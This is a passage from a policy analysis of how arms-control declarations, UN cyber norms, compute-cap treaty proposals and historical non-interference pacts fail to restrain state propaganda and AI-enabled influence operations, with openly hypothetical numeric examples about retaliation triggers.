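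The U.S. State Department (2023) described the Declaration's subject as military use of "the full range of AI applications", so the Declaration seems to cover an army unit that writes propaganda with a language model. But its measures govern how carefully armed forces use AI and let them use it for any lawful purpose. If the Pentagon used a chatbot to repeat its campaign against Chinese vaccines, it could comply by testing the chatbot and supervising the staff.

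The REAIM summits (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) have produced three documents, which also have no legal force. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, more than 50 states endorsed the first, from The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the second, from Seoul in 2024. The United States and China both declined to endorse the third, from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, though at least one of them had endorsed each earlier document.

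About a third of the countries present signed the A Coruña Declaration on the day. Waldersee (2026) reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that tension between Washington and its European allies made some governments hesitate. Grantland and colleagues link the American refusal to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which objects to international efforts that promote "burdensome" regulations. The list of signatories has since grown to 45 states (Spain's Foreign Ministry, *A Coruña Declaration*, 2026).

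Even if the United States and China had signed the REAIM document, it would have made little difference to influence operations. The document covers legal reviews of weapons, training, audit trails and crisis communication, but never mentions propaganda, disinformation or elections. The closest passage calls for protecting data against "poisoning or other manipulation". A military that followed it would guard its own systems against planted material like the Pravda network's articles, but could still plant such material for other countries' chatbots.

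Talks on autonomous weapons have gone further. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. The expert group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (United Nations transcript, 2026). On 21 November the treaty's 128 members told the group to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

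The convention's members put off deciding whether the instrument will be legally binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus and that the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers the technology. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to them.

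Whatever the GGE on LAWS writes will probably not cover influence operations, because even the broadest reading of its draft definition requires a weapon. The group's working draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe long arguments over whether to keep the word "lethal" and whether a system must perform all three functions. In the commercial network that Anthropic exposed in 2025, Claude assessed posts and decided how each fake persona should react, which sounds similar to those functions but involved no weapon.

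Bruun and colleagues also point out that the United Nations separates military AI from civilian AI. Its new scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance cover only non-military uses. In the military discussions, states have named eleven priorities for future talks, including human control, data governance and systems that directly support combat, but none concerns propaganda. Pearson notes in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* that the EU's AI Act has a similar boundary, because it exempts national security and defence. An influence operation can involve both sides of this division. Soldiers or intelligence officers may run it, but they use commercial chatbots and civilian platforms, so neither group of diplomats has clear responsibility for it.

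Treaties on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, have been proposed but not adopted. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how such a treaty might end, using the example of a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. The dangers it lists include human extinction, a breakdown of deterrence, engineered pandemics and rising unemployment. A propagandist would violate this treaty only by training a model with more computing power than the cap allows.

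| Agreement | Status in December 2026 | Where the line lies | Are influence operations inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | Voluntary; 54 states by March 2024 | Careful and lawful military use of AI | In part: it covers an army's use of AI but doesn't forbid propaganda |
| REAIM *Pathways to Action* | Voluntary; 45 states, without the US or China | Military AI, from design to retirement | Not mentioned |
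| Rules on autonomous weapons | Drafting due in 2027 and 2028; legal force undecided | Weapons that find and engage targets without human intervention | No |
| Frontier AI treaties | Proposals only | Computing power used in training | No, unless the sponsor trains a very large model |

### A trigger that never fires

A small example shows why an attack trigger fails even when everyone obeys the agreement. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has a real unit for measuring the harm of propaganda.

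Suppose two states agree that either may retaliate if a single act by the other does at least 100 units of harm. One then runs 30 influence operations a year, each doing 8 units of harm. They do 30 × 8 = 240 units in total, more than twice the trigger, but the victim may not retaliate because no single operation reaches 100. The agreement therefore doesn't limit the total harm a state can do if it divides its work into small operations, which is easy with a propaganda campaign.

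The victim therefore asks to count the yearly total instead. That total, 240 units, is well over the threshold, but the victim also has to show who was responsible. If it can prove its neighbour's role in 40% of the operations, or 12 of the 30, the provable harm is 12 × 8 = 96 units, and the trigger still doesn't fire. Even 40% would be a good result. The EU's diplomatic service attributed 35% of the incidents it studied in 2025, and it was not trying to prove a case to a hostile government.

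Counting the total is still an improvement, but a sponsor that knows the trigger *T* and the provable share *p* can do just under *T*/*p* units of harm a year without consequences. With a trigger of 100 and a share of 0.4, the limit is just under 250 units. If investigators could prove 80% of the operations, it would fall to just under 125, and if they could prove all of them, to just under 100. The sponsor can also lower the share, for instance by using contractors whose orders nobody can trace. At 20%, it could do just under 500 units of harm.

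Real governments would have a harder time than these imaginary ones. The victim would have to defend counting a fake video that may have changed no votes as 8 units, and a sponsor accused of 104 units could reply that the true number was 90.

### The price of a lower trigger

The obvious fix is to lower the trigger until ordinary operations cross it. If the victim got a trigger of 5 units for a single act, all 12 operations that it can prove would count.

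However, the country also produces its own hoaxes, rumours and partisan deepfakes. Suppose 200 homegrown incidents a year do at least 5 units of harm each, and investigators wrongly blame the neighbour for 5% of them. The victim then has 10 false alarms and 12 true ones, so nearly half its alarms are false. Very few homegrown incidents would have reached the old trigger of 100 units. If one a year did, the same error rate would produce one false alarm every twenty years on average.

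Finally, suppose each alarm carries a 2% chance of military retaliation. With 22 alarms a year, the chance of at least one retaliation is 1 − 0.98²², or about 36%. The table covers only false alarms.

| | Trigger at 100 units | Trigger at 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms a year | 0 | 12 |
| False alarms a year | 0.05 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one strike over a false alarm within ten years | About 1% | About 87% |

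The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but it is hard to lower the trigger without causing more false accusations against foreign governments, because any country has far more small scandals than large ones. The danger also depends on what response the agreement permits. If the accusing country could only cancel visas, ten false accusations a year would be embarrassing but wouldn't kill anyone.

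Richard Maass, a political scientist, reaches a similar conclusion without numbers in *Legal Deterrence by Denial* (Texas National Security Review, 2025). He thinks widening self-defence to cover severe election interference and sabotage would fail as a deterrent, because states choose gray-zone methods where the other side doesn't want a war, and a legal right to fight one doesn't change that. The change would also give governments a reason to strike early and give aggressive ones a new pretext.

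### Salami tactics and the initiative

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who shaped Cold War thinking about deterrence, described the sponsor's method in *Arms and Influence* (1966) with a story about a child whose parent tells him to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it, which hardly counts as going in. Nobody objects, so he stands up, and no more of him is wet than before. Then he starts to wade, and soon the parent is shouting at him not to swim out of sight. The parent could have stopped him at any point, but no single step seemed worth a fight.

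These are salami tactics, which work when small offences shade into large ones with no obvious break between them. Schelling thought loopholes would be less inviting if a country had a reputation for sometimes reacting when it didn't have to. NATO follows the same reasoning when it refuses to say how much hybrid activity would amount to an armed attack.

In ordinary deterrence, Maass explains, the attacker has the hard decision, because it must cross a clear line and risk war. A sponsor that stays below the line shifts that decision to the defender, which must either absorb a small loss or be the one to escalate. Maass calls this advantage strategic initiative. Escalating is hard for the defender because the sponsor's methods don't legally justify force, responsibility is in doubt, and the stakes are too small to be worth a war. The defender's public and allies are therefore likely to urge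 restraint, and the sponsor knows this.

According to Maass, international law helped to create the gray zone. The statute of the International Criminal Court, building on a 1974 UN resolution, defines an act of aggression as a use of armed force, so unarmed acts cannot qualify. Invasion therefore carries a much heavier legal stigma than hostile acts that stop short of it. States can follow the rules and still undermine the independence of other countries, which the rules are meant to protect. This definition also restrains the victim, because a government that answers propaganda with missiles becomes the aggressor.

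Maass argues from law and well-known cases, such as China's use of fishing vessels to harass its neighbours. He does not measure how often legal rules, rather than fear of war, hold a defender back. A country next to a nuclear power would hesitate to shoot over a deepfake even if the UN Charter allowed it. His account of the initiative is convincing, but the law may be a smaller part of the explanation than he suggests.

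Salami tactics also suit gaining territory better than changing opinion. China keeps an artificial island once it has built one, but the effect of a lie may fade. In the large British experiment on AI persuasion, much of the effect on people's views faded within a month. Thirty operations that each do 8 units of harm may therefore add up to fewer than 240 units by the end of the year. Damage to trust in elections might last longer, but no study has established how much of it accumulates.

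Maass proposes a new legal category, gray zone aggression, for unarmed acts against another state's sovereignty, territory or political independence. States would criminalize the methods themselves, share intelligence to identify those responsible, and cooperate on arrests. He insists on keeping the category separate from armed aggression so that it never justifies military force, which avoids the worst danger in the worked example.

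The proposal could also threaten political speech. Maass includes disinformation in his list of possible examples, and he admits that propaganda can closely resemble protected political speech. Russia and China both fear foreign support for uprisings at home, and Maass thinks this might lead them to join. He expects that their participation would probably bring "substantial human rights costs". Under a vague definition, either government could prosecute a local journalist who worked with a foreign broadcaster.

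### Would a cap on computing power do better?

A capability threshold avoids the main flaw of an attack trigger because it limits equipment, and a state can't get around that limit by dividing a campaign into small operations. For AI, the best-developed proposal is a limit on training compute, the computing power used to train a model.

Inspectors could check much of this. A company or government training a frontier model needs thousands of advanced chips, a large power supply and cooling, and the chips come from a concentrated supply chain. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest tracking the chips first, because secret data centres may be hard to find. Inspectors would count chips at the factory or in declared data centres, and use cameras to check that none leave the data centres. Alternatively, a chip could prove its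 rough location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the time each reply takes limits how far away the chip can be.

The next step is compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, and a verifier repeats some of that work in a facility both sides trust. The data centre passes if the results match and the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

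Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent kinds of evidence that could support such a check:

- security features built into the chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things like electricity use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

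The first three still need a lot of research before they could withstand a state determined to cheat. The others are available sooner, but their success depends on people talking.

Politics would also limit verification. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the talks on a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so both sides discussed inspections. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a full ban, and the treaty they signed that year excluded underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections.

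Daley expects the same problem with AI, because information that proves a rival is under the cap also shows how quickly it could build something dangerous. Fear of spying leads each side to reveal less, and the resulting doubt leads the other to demand more. He still considers training compute defensible to monitor for now, but a poor permanent measure, because better algorithms get more from the same computing power and some models gain new abilities by doing more calculation when they answer a question.

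Even if the system that Baker and colleagues propose worked perfectly, it would catch almost no propaganda. It covers the use of thousands of AI chips for several months and deliberately excludes smaller activities, partly to limit intrusion and the concentration of power. That is a sensible choice for frontier AI, but almost all influence operations use too little computing power to be covered.

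A rough calculation, again with invented inputs, shows how far below the line influence operations fall. Suppose a state wants chatbots to hold a long conversation with each of 50 million foreign voters, and the model writes 3,000 tokens (word fragments) per conversation, or 150 billion in total. If one data-centre chip can write 5,000 tokens a second when it handles many conversations at once, the job takes 30 million seconds of chip time, or about a dozen chips for a month. Reading the voters' replies would add to this, and a larger model would be slower. But a line drawn at thousands of chips for several months would still be hundreds of times higher. Nobody has caught a state attempting a campaign anywhere near this size, and an operator who only wants some posts each day can use one computer.

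The cap also limits how states train models, but propaganda comes from using them. Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring inference, the running of a finished model, is difficult because a verifier has to know about every copy. One of their more promising ideas is to restrict how much data can move in and out of a group of chips. This would prevent the chips from taking part in a large training run, but they could still produce text efficiently. A data centre could therefore comply with the agreement while being used to produce propaganda.

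Models that are already public are a further problem, because no treaty can recall downloaded copies. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, conclude that controlling the supply chain is not enough because models are freely available. They write about hacking, which often requires a more capable model than writing a false post does, so their point applies even more strongly to influence operations.

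Negotiators could set the cap low enough to include small models, but to enforce it, inspectors would need access to ordinary computers in homes and offices. Daley borrows a comparison from Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and do one job. A fermenter might be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and it stands in a factory full of legitimate trade secrets. A laptop running a language model is even harder to police than a fermenter, because there are far more laptops and the same program can write both school essays and fake testimony.

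A cap on training might still help if much larger models turned out to be much more persuasive. Experiments so far suggest that extra size adds little, but they tested older models. Superhuman persuasion would be a reason to watch the largest training runs, but watching them would not help with the operations that states run today.

### The case for keeping thresholds high

Defenders of attack triggers can accept the worked example and still prefer the trigger at 100 units, mainly because it caps escalation. Maass quotes Hal Brands, a historian of American strategy, who credits US alliances and military power with deterring open aggression. In the example, the sponsor does 240 units of harm a year through propaganda but never bombs a power station. If the trigger prevented one such attack, the agreement could easily be worth having. Russia's restraint towards NATO countries since 2022 supports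 this argument, though nuclear weapons and alliances deserve much of the credit.

A high trigger is also easier to understand. Schelling argued that rivals can respect a limit without negotiating it if the limit is simple enough for both to recognise. His example was poison gas, where both sides can recognise "no gas" but would argue about how much "some gas" allows. A missile strike happens at a definite time and leaves wreckage and casualties, so both governments usually know whether there has been one. This advantage is weaker for cyber attacks, since governments disagree about which ones count as force. It would disappear for influence operations, because governments would argue about whether an operation had reached a trigger of 5 units, just as they would argue about the amount of gas.

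The third argument concerns speech. If propaganda could trigger self-defence, Iran or Russia could claim a right to answer foreign news broadcasts with force, since official texts from both countries already treat mass persuasion as possible intervention or information war. A democratic leader who had publicly called a fake video an armed attack would also be under pressure to respond.

These arguments apply to any threshold that permits military force, but they give weaker support to the claim that harm below the threshold is tolerable. The Philippines, for example, had no threshold to invoke against the Pentagon's vaccine campaign. Maass also warns that gray-zone aggression raises the risk of war, since a government that has put up with years of interference may eventually overreact to one more incident.

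They also do not count against conduct rules with modest penalties. A state could promise not to impersonate another country's citizens, for example, and accept sanctions or the loss of some diplomats' visas if it broke the promise. Article 51 would not change. Such a rule would still depend on attribution, and a careful sponsor would often escape punishment. But victims would not need to measure harm or wait for a disaster before responding, and a mistaken accusation could be settled with an apology.

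## Why did the UN talks on cyber norms leave influence operations unsettled?

UN members have discussed the security of computer networks since 1998 but have never agreed on whether that subject includes the content sent over them. Russia and China think it does. Western governments have kept content out of the talks because they fear that a rule against harmful information would license censorship. The talks produced eleven voluntary norms, which apply in peacetime, even without an armed attack. They protect infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, but none forbids propaganda.

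### "Information security" and "cybersecurity"

Russia brought the subject to the General Assembly in 1998 with a draft resolution, the first of its kind according to *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Russian officials called the subject "information security" and used the term broadly in their domestic documents. The doctrine that Vladimir Putin signed in September 2000, for example, aimed to prevent illegal "informational and psychological influences on the mass consciousness of society".

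Alexander Seger, who ran the Council of Europe's committee on cybercrime, quotes that line in an October 2025 article for Just Security, an online law journal. He argues that Russia has spent 25 years trying to export the idea behind it, that each government should control its country's information space and protect it from outsiders. Russia, China and four Central Asian states counted "harmful" information as a threat in their 2009 agreement. Their definition included anything that "distorts the perception of the political system", the social order, foreign policy or a population's "spiritual, moral and cultural values". Information could meet this definition even if it was true and its source was open.

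American and European diplomats preferred the word "cybersecurity", by which they meant protecting computers, networks and data from intruders. They thought the talks should cover a virus that shuts down a power station but not a newspaper article, however much damage the article does.

This disagreement contributed to the failure of the first attempt at a common text. The Assembly had appointed a group of governmental experts from 15 countries, who met in private and could report only if all of them agreed. They ended without a report in 2005, partly because they could not agree on whether to discuss content as well as infrastructure. Later groups got around the problem with careful wording. The UN now refers to security "of and in the use of" information and communications technologies, or ICTs. A Western diplomat can take "of" to mean the protection of networks, and a Russian one "in the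 use of" to mean whatever people do with them.

### What the eleven norms cover

Expert groups issued consensus reports in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021, according to ICT4Peace (2025), a foundation that follows the talks. In 2013 the experts agreed that international law, including the UN Charter, applies online. In 2015 they added the eleven voluntary norms, and the General Assembly called on all its members to be guided by them. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) contains the full text of the norms, with explanations. The table shortens each norm and applies it to the fake video of James Talarico from October 2026.

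| Norm | What a state should do | Does it cover the Talarico video? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Cooperate to keep ICTs stable and prevent harmful practices | Only in spirit, since it names no particular act |
| (b) | Weigh all the evidence and context before blaming anyone for an incident | It asks the accuser to be careful |
| (c) | Not knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful acts | Only if the video broke international law, which it probably didn't |
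| (d) | Cooperate against terrorist and criminal uses | Possibly, if posting it was a crime |
| (e) | Respect human rights online, including free expression | It limits how a government may respond |
| (f) | Not damage or impair another state's critical infrastructure, contrary to international law | No |
| (g) | Protect its own critical infrastructure | No |
| (h) | Answer requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack | No |
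| (i) | Keep supply chains sound and stop the spread of malicious tools | No |
| (j) | Encourage people to report software flaws | No |
| (k) | Not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, or misuse its own | No |

All eleven norms apply in peacetime, and norm (k) is the clearest conduct rule among them. It protects emergency response teams, the specialists who help organisations recover from a hack. A state that sabotages another country's team breaks the norm even if the team is working again the next morning, and the victim doesn't have to show that the sabotage was a use of force.

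Norm (f) is weaker than it looks. It applies only to activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so a government that denies that remote hacking can violate sovereignty may also deny that it has broken the norm. In 2021 the experts gave examples of critical infrastructure, including energy, water, health care and "electoral processes", and left each state to add its own. A government could in theory add its newspapers or social media platforms, but this would do little against propaganda, because the norm protects a service from damage or impairment, and X was working normally when it carried the Talarico video.

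The experts also wrote that norms do not "limit or prohibit action that is otherwise consistent with international law". Since most influence operations are probably lawful, a norm against covert propaganda would have to depart from that principle.

States don't always keep these promises. On 23 December 2015, the day the Assembly passed its resolution on the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in western Ukraine. The US Justice Department later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia had sent an expert to the group that wrote the norms. The norms gave other governments an agreed standard to cite when they condemned attacks like this one, but governments have no equivalent standard for influence operations.

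### The failure of 2017

The next expert group had 25 members and broke up in June 2017 without a report. Its members disagreed mainly over how a victim state may respond. Western experts wanted to state that self-defence, countermeasures and the law of armed conflict apply to cyber operations. The Cuban expert publicly refused, arguing that treating a hack as an armed attack under Article 51 would turn cyberspace into a theatre of war and let powerful states punish whomever they accused. Russia and China reportedly shared his objection. Michele Markoff, the American expert, replied that governments unwilling to affirm these rules seemed to believe they could act online without limits.

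Cuba had reason to worry, because a small country can rarely disprove an American accusation that rests on secret intelligence. But the breakdown shows how hard it is to agree on attack triggers. The experts were so divided over the parts of the law that depend on an attack or another wrongful act that they published nothing, while the peacetime norms remained in place and every later group reaffirmed them.

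In 2018 the Assembly split the talks in two, as IDSA's *UN Cyber OEWG Ends after Five-Year Run* recounts. A Russian-backed resolution created an open-ended working group that any member state could join, and a US-backed one created another expert group. Both groups reported in 2021. The experts got past the 2017 dispute mostly by softening the wording. They noted "the inherent right of States to take measures consistent with international law", as the Charter recognises it, and asked for further study. The phrase clearly refers to self-defence without using the word. They also accepted that humanitarian law applies during armed conflict, and added that recalling its principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict".

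A second working group, chaired by Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, met from 2021 and adopted its final report on 11 July 2025. Its members listed the legal principles they all reaffirmed, including the ban on the use of force and the rule of non-intervention, but left out self-defence and countermeasures.

### A threat without a rule

Influence operations entered the UN texts in 2021, but only in the chapter on threats. The experts noted a "worrying increase" in states' use of covert information campaigns to influence another state's processes, systems and stability. They warned that such campaigns undermine trust and could escalate. Russia, China and the United States all had experts in the group, so all three accepted that description.

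The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) repeats the passage almost word for word, adding that countries emerging from war are among the targets. It also notes that language models and other generative AI make malicious activity easier, and gives deepfakes as an example. Its only recommendation on all the threats it describes, from ransomware to covert campaigns, is to continue discussing them.

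Elsewhere in the same report, states agreed that conduct that isn't a use of force may still violate sovereignty or the rule of non-intervention, "depending on the circumstances". But they didn't define coercion, so the legal status of a fake video is as doubtful as before.

The UN talks can deal with the hacking in an influence operation. In a campaign that researchers call Ghostwriter, which UNIDIR says influenced the talks, hackers broke into news sites and politicians' accounts in Poland and the Baltic states and used them to publish invented stories, many of them about NATO. Diplomats who disagreed about the stories could still discuss the break-ins. The people behind the Talarico video opened an account on X instead of breaking into one, so diplomats had no break-in to discuss.

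### The Global Mechanism

Resolution 80/16 replaced the temporary groups with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. Its full 25-word name combines the title of Russia's old resolutions with that of the American one. All 193 UN members belong to it. It works in five-year cycles, with a plenary in each of the first four years and a review conference in the fifth.

Governments argued longest over the working groups of the UN's new Global Mechanism. Rupp (2026), in *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*, explains that France and its partners wanted the groups to work on practical problems, while Russia wanted them to follow the existing chapters. Late in the talks, Gafoor suggested a group on international law. Some Western governments feared that Russia would use it to promote a convention on international information security, which Russia had proposed in the talks in March 2023.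 The final compromise has one group on specific challenges, one on helping countries build their defences, and none on law.

The old disputes also carried over into the Mechanism. At its organisational session in March 2026, Russia objected to how the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, had been nominated. Most delegations wanted to focus on carrying out the existing framework. Only China stressed that developing it further was equally important, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*.

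The first full plenary met in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. UNIDIR's summary, *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, lists disinformation among the top concerns, alongside ransomware, attacks on critical infrastructure, AI, state proxies and commercial hacking tools. France, Japan and Brazil were among the states worried about AI. Delegates described AI as a force multiplier that finds software flaws, produces convincing deepfakes in bulk and helps attackers who have few resources. Some also asked the Mechanism not to duplicate other UN work on AI.

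Russia used the week to press for legally binding agreements, according to NAIIS, a Russian information security association that took part in an online meeting beforehand. NAIIS thinks the Mechanism's most important task is to move towards binding obligations based on Russia's proposed convention. Russia also offered cyber exercises for developing countries and wanted improvements to the UN's directory of contact points for cyber incidents.

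China submitted *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The paper calls for non-interference in internal affairs and for new international rules that keep pace with AI, and says no country should sabotage another's critical infrastructure. It also introduces "digital sovereignty", which the ministry presents as the next step after its earlier principle of cyber sovereignty. The paper does not name disinformation or propaganda, but a broad reading of non-interference would cover both.

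The two working groups will meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. Australia and Egypt will lead the one on new threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands will lead the one on the skills needed to protect it. Neither will focus on disinformation, although delegates named it among their main worries in July. The groups could still discuss deepfakes that threaten infrastructure, such as a clone of an engineer's voice used to get into a power company's network.

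The Mechanism's rules on outsiders may also matter, because private researchers found most of what the public knows about Storm-1516, the operation behind the Talarico video. According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, if any government objects to an organisation without formal UN status, that organisation can attend the plenary only if the objection is overridden by consensus. A government could therefore keep out a laboratory that had exposed its operations. Some states have already objected to several applicants, and they defend the procedure as a way to keep politics out of the discussions.

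Other parts of the UN do discuss content. Global Issues' *Collective action needed to tackle global information crisis, UN-led dialogue hears* (2026) describes a meeting on "information integrity" that Brazil, the UN Secretariat and two UN agencies held during the Assembly's opening weeks in September 2026. The participants, including journalists, academics and companies, called for more cooperation based on a set of UN principles. Those principles aren't binding, and this work is separate from the negotiations on how states should behave towards each other.

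### The cybercrime convention

Russia also pursued content rules through criminal law. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 helps police forces work together on hacking and fraud, and 82 countries have joined it. Russia helped draft it but never signed, objecting to a clause on cross-border access to data. Russia wanted a UN treaty instead.

Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026) traces how the wording of Russia's proposal changed. Russian officials presented a draft against "cybercrime" in July 2016, at a forum held under the auspices of the FSB, the security service. By October 2017 the draft concerned "information crime", and the 2019 General Assembly resolution that launched the negotiations referred to using ICTs "for criminal purposes". Each change left more room for offences that don't involve breaking into computers.

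Russia asked for offences such as extremism and "incitement to subversive or armed activities". China, Iran and India also wanted to punish some kinds of speech, according to another Just Security article. The Assembly left these proposals out of the convention it adopted on 24 December 2024. The convention has a narrow list of crimes, largely copied from the Budapest Convention, and includes human rights safeguards that Iran, supported by Russia, had tried to remove by vote.

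The convention is not yet in force. According to Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, 96 countries have signed it, though not the United States. Three have ratified it, and 40 must do so before it takes effect. The Russian government plans to ratify it with reservations.

As part of the compromise, the Assembly also promised talks on a protocol that could add more crimes. Russia has submitted a draft covering extremism, arms trafficking, terrorist financing and crimes involving AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*. The United States thinks it is too early to discuss a protocol to an untested treaty. Brazil supports the process but has warned against adding offences that lack broad international agreement.

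The negotiating committee will meet in Vienna in January 2027 but may not discuss the protocol. Governments were deadlocked for part of 2026 over the committee's rules of procedure, and Global Initiative, which studies organised crime, reports that they have to settle these first.

Even a broad protocol would do little about state propaganda. Criminal-law treaties depend on each government to pursue suspects on its own territory, and Russia's constitution forbids it to extradite its citizens. If Storm-1516 works for Russian military intelligence, Moscow won't hand over its operators. But Moscow could ask other countries for the emails of a Russian journalist in exile. The convention lets governments refuse requests that amount to political persecution, but a government friendly to Moscow might grant them.

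### The argument for rules on content

Russia and China argued in the 2000s that a state could be destabilised through information without anyone damaging a computer, and they have a better case than Western diplomats usually admit. American and European governments mostly treated the argument as an excuse for censorship, until Russian operations in 2016 persuaded many of them that foreign propaganda was a security problem. The UN's description of covert campaigns, which Western experts accepted in 2021, is close to what Russia had been saying.

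Non-interference is also an old principle, and a smaller country such as the Philippines, the target of the Pentagon's vaccine campaign, has good reason to want it in a binding treaty. Most of the platforms that carry such campaigns are American, and China, in its paper, objects to private companies governing in place of states. Western governments restrict foreign content too. The European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from broadcasting in the bloc in March 2022.

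In 2015 China, Russia and four Central Asian states sent the Assembly a proposed code of conduct. Its signatories would promise not to use ICTs to interfere in other countries' internal affairs or to undermine their political and social stability. This rule would apply even without an attack, and it would cover the Talarico video. The 2021 experts "noted" the proposal and did nothing more with it.

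The human rights objection is that these rules would also cover legitimate speech. True reporting about corruption can weaken a government's stability, and an honest history book can "distort" the official view of society. Russian courts have declared Alexei Navalny's anti-corruption foundation and the "international LGBT movement" extremist, so a treaty against extremism would mean something quite different in Russia than in Norway. The Global Network Initiative's *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention* warns that governments already use cybercrime laws to expand surveillance and restrict expression. A commentary in The Cipher Brief argues that Russia wants a UN treaty to legitimise its censorship. The experts' explanation of norm (e) also supports the objection, since it affirms a right to receive information "regardless of frontiers".

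Russia's conduct strengthens the objection. Four days after Russian troops invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russia's representative at the first session of the cybercrime talks, speaking for Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov, named sovereignty and non-interference as guiding principles for the treaty.

On balance, the objection defeats the rules that Russia and China have proposed, because those rules are based on how information affects a government, but it doesn't defeat every possible rule. The EU's ban on RT shows that Western governments also consider some foreign speech too dangerous to broadcast, and they have not explained at the UN how they would limit the power to ban such speech if other states claimed it.

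### Why infrastructure was easier

States could agree to protect infrastructure because they didn't have to agree about politics first. A power station supplies the same electricity whoever is in office, and engineers can usually tell when somebody has damaged it. Every government also has power stations to protect. By promising not to sabotage a rival's grid in peacetime, a government gives up little that it would defend in public.

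Governments would give up much more by promising not to destabilise a rival through information, because that promise would put broadcasters such as the BBC's Russian service and China's CGTN at risk, and no government trusts its rivals to decide what counts as news.

A promise not to impersonate people would be closer to the infrastructure norms, because whether a foreign agency has posed as a former pupil from San Antonio is a question of fact, regardless of what the false pupil said about Talarico. Such a norm could bind only governments and leave private citizens free to write anonymously. But impersonation is useful to the governments that would have to give it up. Russian, Chinese and Iranian operators have all posed as other people, as did the American soldiers who pretended to be Filipinos. Neither camp at the UN has made such a promise its main demand.

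## What became of earlier agreements on propaganda and interference?

Since 1933, governments have promised several times to stay out of each other's politics or to stop spreading false news. These promises applied in peacetime, so they avoided the main fault of a trigger that requires an armed attack. Most still achieved little, because governments lost nothing by breaking them. Two later cases went better for a few years. The Soviet press dropped its story that the United States had made the AIDS virus, and Chinese theft of American trade secrets fell around the time of a 2015 pledge.

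### Roosevelt and Litvinov, 1933

*Communications between the President Franklin D. Roosevelt and Maxim Litvinov* (Roosevelt and Litvinov, 1933) contains the broadest of these promises, exchanged on the day the United States recognised the Soviet government. Litvinov, the Soviet foreign minister, wrote that his government would refrain from "any act overt or covert" liable to injure the tranquillity, prosperity, order or security of any part of the United States. The promise covered every organisation under direct or indirect Soviet control, including any that took Soviet money.

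Litvinov's wording is much stricter than today's law on proxies, under which paying and arming the contras did not make the United States responsible for their atrocities. Under his wording, a fake video made by a contractor paid by Moscow would be a breach if it was liable to disturb American life, even if nobody believed it.

Roosevelt made the same promise in return, but only "within the limits of the powers conferred by the Constitution". Neither man proposed a way to check the other's conduct or handle complaints.

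In the summer of 1935 the Communist International, the Moscow-based body that directed communist parties abroad, held a congress at which American communists reported on their work. When Washington protested, Moscow replied that it had no responsibility for the International, although Litvinov had promised not to let organisations seeking to overthrow the American system operate on Soviet territory. The evidence was strong because the delegates had spoken openly, but the Roosevelt administration wanted to keep relations with Moscow and took no serious reprisal.

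### False news by radio, 1936

By the 1930s, governments could reach foreign listeners directly by radio. The *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (League of Nations, 1937), agreed in Geneva in September 1936, required each party to stop broadcasts from its territory that incited people elsewhere to disorder or war. Each party also had to stop broadcasts likely to harm "good international understanding" through statements that the broadcasters knew, or ought to have known, were false. Parties had to correct errors promptly and hold private stations to the same rules. Anyone with a radio could collect evidence of a breach. Parties would try to settle disputes through diplomacy first, and then through arbitration or a court.

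The governments whose broadcasts caused most concern did not join the convention. Italy left the conference before the signing, as the Poverty Bay Herald's *Influence of Radio* (1936) reported, and Germany and Japan never signed. The United States declined to join because of its free speech protections. A British MP asked whether the convention would prevent its members from answering propaganda from countries outside it (Hansard, 1937). The convention came into force in April 1938, and there is no record of any state using it against another.

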